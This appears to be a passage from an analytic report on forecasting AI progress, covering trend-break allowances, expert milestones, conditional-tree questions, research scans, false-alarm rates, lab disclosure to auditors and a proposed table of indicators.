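Allowing for a break widens the upper tail more than it moves the median in every row. If the chance of a break is 25 percent a year, the median stays the same for about 29 months, after which a break is more likely than not. Over five years, the median rises 22-fold. A forecaster who looks decades ahead, as Cotra did, therefore can't treat a possible break as relevant only to extreme cases.

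Both the 25 percent and the halving are illustrative. METR's record of time horizons goes back to 2019 and contains roughly one lasting acceleration, which suggests a rate of about 13 percent a year. At that rate, the two-year 90th percentile is about 47-fold, but one event is very weak evidence for a rate. A fuller version would also include breaks that slow progress, for example if companies stop increasing their spending on compute.

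The method can be tried on recent history. The best public models had a time horizon of about one hour in March 2025. At the old growth rate, they would have reached about 7 hours by November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours. A forecaster who included the possible break would have given a result of 27 hours or more about one chance in seven, which makes it surprising but well inside the range.

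This isn't a fair test, because the example's faster rate almost matches the 3.6-month doubling time that METR has since measured. METR also changed its tasks, and by March 2025 there was already some evidence of an acceleration. An allowance of the wrong size would have helped less. For OpenAI's pretraining loss, a forecaster who allowed for the rate to double would still have been far off, because the rate rose about sevenfold.

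Allowing for a break makes a forecast less wrong when a new route arrives and lets people plan for the 75-fold case without naming the method that would produce it, but it gives no warning that a new route is coming. The AI Futures Project does something similar when it gives a 45 percent probability to growth faster than exponential.

### Milestones chosen by experts

Surveys usually ask experts for dates, but Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) object in *Artificial Canaries* that a date doesn't show why experts disagree or what would change their minds. They suggest looking for *canaries*, early signs named after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air. Experts list milestones on the way to an important event, then graph which ones depend on which others. The canaries are the milestones that many others depend on.

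The method assumes that abilities build on one another, so one advance can open up progress in many areas at once. Cremer and Whittlestone give the example of training neural networks with many layers, which led to unexpectedly fast progress in image recognition, translation and speech recognition, though such an example is easy to choose in hindsight. They call the method a prototype and illustrate it with the harms of language models and progress towards human-level AI.

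An expert group might have drawn a useful graph in early 2024. Long mathematical arguments, software repair and multi-hour tasks all require a model to notice its own mistakes, so reliable self-correction would have been a natural canary. Even the strongest models lacked this ability when Snell and colleagues tested run-time computation in August 2024, but reasoning models learned it within months. The canary would have changed at about the time the new route appeared, but nearly a year before reasoning models won gold medals at the mathematical olympiad.

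The canary would have worked because it specified an ability but not how to achieve it. A narrower milestone, such as "Reinforcement learning takes up a tenth of training compute", would detect progress only by the route the experts already had in mind.

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested a related method. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters between May 2022 and October 2023. They asked each person which events would most change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 questions with definite outcomes. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their own estimate of that risk.

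A question's *value of information* depends on both estimates. In a simple version, it is the expected size of the change in the forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives an outcome a 10 percent chance. An event with a 20 percent chance of happening would raise that to 30 percent, and its absence would lower it to 5 percent. The expected change is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5, or 8 percentage points. If an event would raise the forecast to 60 percent but has only a 1 percent chance of happening, the expected change is just 1 point.

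McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions that resolve by 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in 40.

The result is encouraging about using interviews to find good questions, but it measures only what eight people expect to learn. Nobody can check those expectations until the questions start to resolve in 2030. All the experts were also highly concerned about AI risk, and the process took a lot of work, with more than 20 interviews and 75 carefully worded questions.

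Conditional trees would not have helped anyone anticipate reasoning models, even though the interviews ended 11 months before o1. Of the five questions that the superforecasters found most informative, four were about harm or dangerous abilities and one was about revenue from deep learning. None was about how developers would improve their models. These topics reflect what the institute asked. The same interviews might produce milestones for new routes if they started by asking how capable AI will be in 2030, but nobody has tried this.

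### Small-scale research

Published experiments gave the earliest warning of reasoning models. Jones published a study of Hex in 2021, and Davidson and colleagues published a survey of techniques for language models in 2023. Someone who read both before September 2024 had good reason to include run-time computation in a forecast, but could not have predicted when the breakthrough would come.

Scanning would have worked less well for chain of thought, because the results Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021 suggested that it didn't help. A technique that works only on large models can appear to fail in every experiment a small team can afford.

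The NanoGPT speedrun contest gave forecasters evidence that pretraining methods were still improving. METR found that the average speed-up from each contribution since January 2025 had held steady, while OpenAI's loss barely moved for most of that period. Muon, a way of adjusting a model's parameters that was invented for the contest, has since come into wide use. However, contestants train far smaller models than leading laboratories do, and forecasters couldn't tell from the contest's records when a company would combine its improvements in a large run.

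Many small experiments lead to no further progress, so a scan of them is of little use until forecasters know what proportion succeed. They could estimate this by listing, each quarter, every published technique that improves performance at least as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and recording two years later which ones leading developers had adopted. The share adopted would show how much weight to give a new entry.

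### False alarms and free choice

Each added indicator makes a false alarm more likely. With five indicators a forecaster can compare 10 pairs, and with ten indicators 45 pairs. Suppose each pair has a 5 percent chance of disagreeing by accident in a given quarter. If the pairs were independent, there would be at least one false alarm in 40 percent of quarters with five indicators and in 90 percent with ten. Real indicators overlap, so the true figures would be lower, but they would still rise with the number of indicators.

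Waiting for two alarms at once would cut the false alarm rate with five indicators from 40 to about 9 percent, but it would also delay or hide some real changes. WeirdML showed no break when reasoning models arrived, so a rule that required it to agree with the ECI would not have raised an alarm. More false alarms are tolerable if each leads to a few days of investigation than if each triggers a legal duty to stop training.

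More indicators also give people more freedom to choose the one that suits their argument. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has sped up 1.9 times, but the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on choices in the analysis. People who believe little has changed and people who believe the pace has nearly tripled can therefore both cite a defensible number. Fixing the indicators, the formula and the alarm level in advance removes most of this freedom, but it also prevents forecasters from adding an indicator when they meet a route they didn't foresee. A reasonable compromise is to allow additions at set dates and keep reporting the old indicators alongside the new ones.

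Outcome indicators and an allowance for a trend break protect better against routes that nobody has thought of, because they don't depend on a list of inputs. No such list will contain those routes, and an "other" category helps only if people know where to look for entries.

### What laboratories withhold

Companies already hold much of the data that an open set of indicators needs. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026. They saw figures on pretraining, reinforcement learning and the training compute in each area, according to a passage from METR that Mowshowitz quotes. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company wanted to remove "confidential information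 that could accelerate other AI developers".

The withheld material included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and what METR calls key intermediate measures. Midway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion.

Anthropic's stated reason makes sense for a company with competitors, but it points to a lasting problem. A new route is worth most to a company while its rivals don't know about it, so companies will report most freely on familiar routes, the ones forecasters least need information about.

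Public and private accounts can differ in important ways. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low and also finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

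When data is missing, outsiders have to guess which route led to a gain. Anthropic's Mythos models scored well above the earlier trend, and *Over eight months of progress in two* cites leaked information that they belong to a new and larger tier. If size explains the jump, progress might fall back to a slower pace. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone fit a single jump, while Anthropic's unreleased models fit a continuing acceleration. The two readings lead to very different forecasts for 2027.

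*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* describes current disclosure about how AI development works as minimal and recommends more in five categories, including the science of general AI progress. Narrower disclosure might meet less resistance. METR already had the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted evidence. With a similar right, an auditor could publish a yes or no answer on whether a method that contributed almost nothing a year ago has become a major source of gains. Competitors would learn little about how the method works, although they would learn from a "yes" that such a method exists.

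### A specification

The table lists one possible set of indicators. "Tested" means someone has checked the part against data, even if only on past events.

| Part | What to record | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Scores with any method allowed, on tasks from several fields | Tested: registers new routes within months, without advance warning |
| Cost of outcomes | Money spent for each score, including experiments | Tried on one small problem |
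| Inputs by route | Compute for pretraining, reinforcement learning, data generation, experiments and serving users, with growth rates and an "other" category | Proposed; Anthropic has published one week of coarser figures |
| Disagreement | Gap between each model's score and the score its loss predicts, with the alarm level fixed in advance | Tested on past models, never as a live alarm |
| Trend break | A yearly chance that the growth rate changes, in either direction | The arithmetic is sound; the chance and the size are guesses |
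| Milestones | Abilities on which many others depend, reviewed every year | Interviews tested for finding informative questions about extinction risk; proposed for new routes |
| Research scan | Every small-scale gain above fivefold, with a later check on adoption | Proposed |
| Audit | A yes or no answer on whether a new method has become a major source of gains | Proposed |

A forecaster can start on the outcomes, the trend break, the milestones and the research scan without any company's help, and can run the disagreement check on open-weight models. The inputs by route and the audit need laboratories to take part, either voluntarily or because a law requires it.
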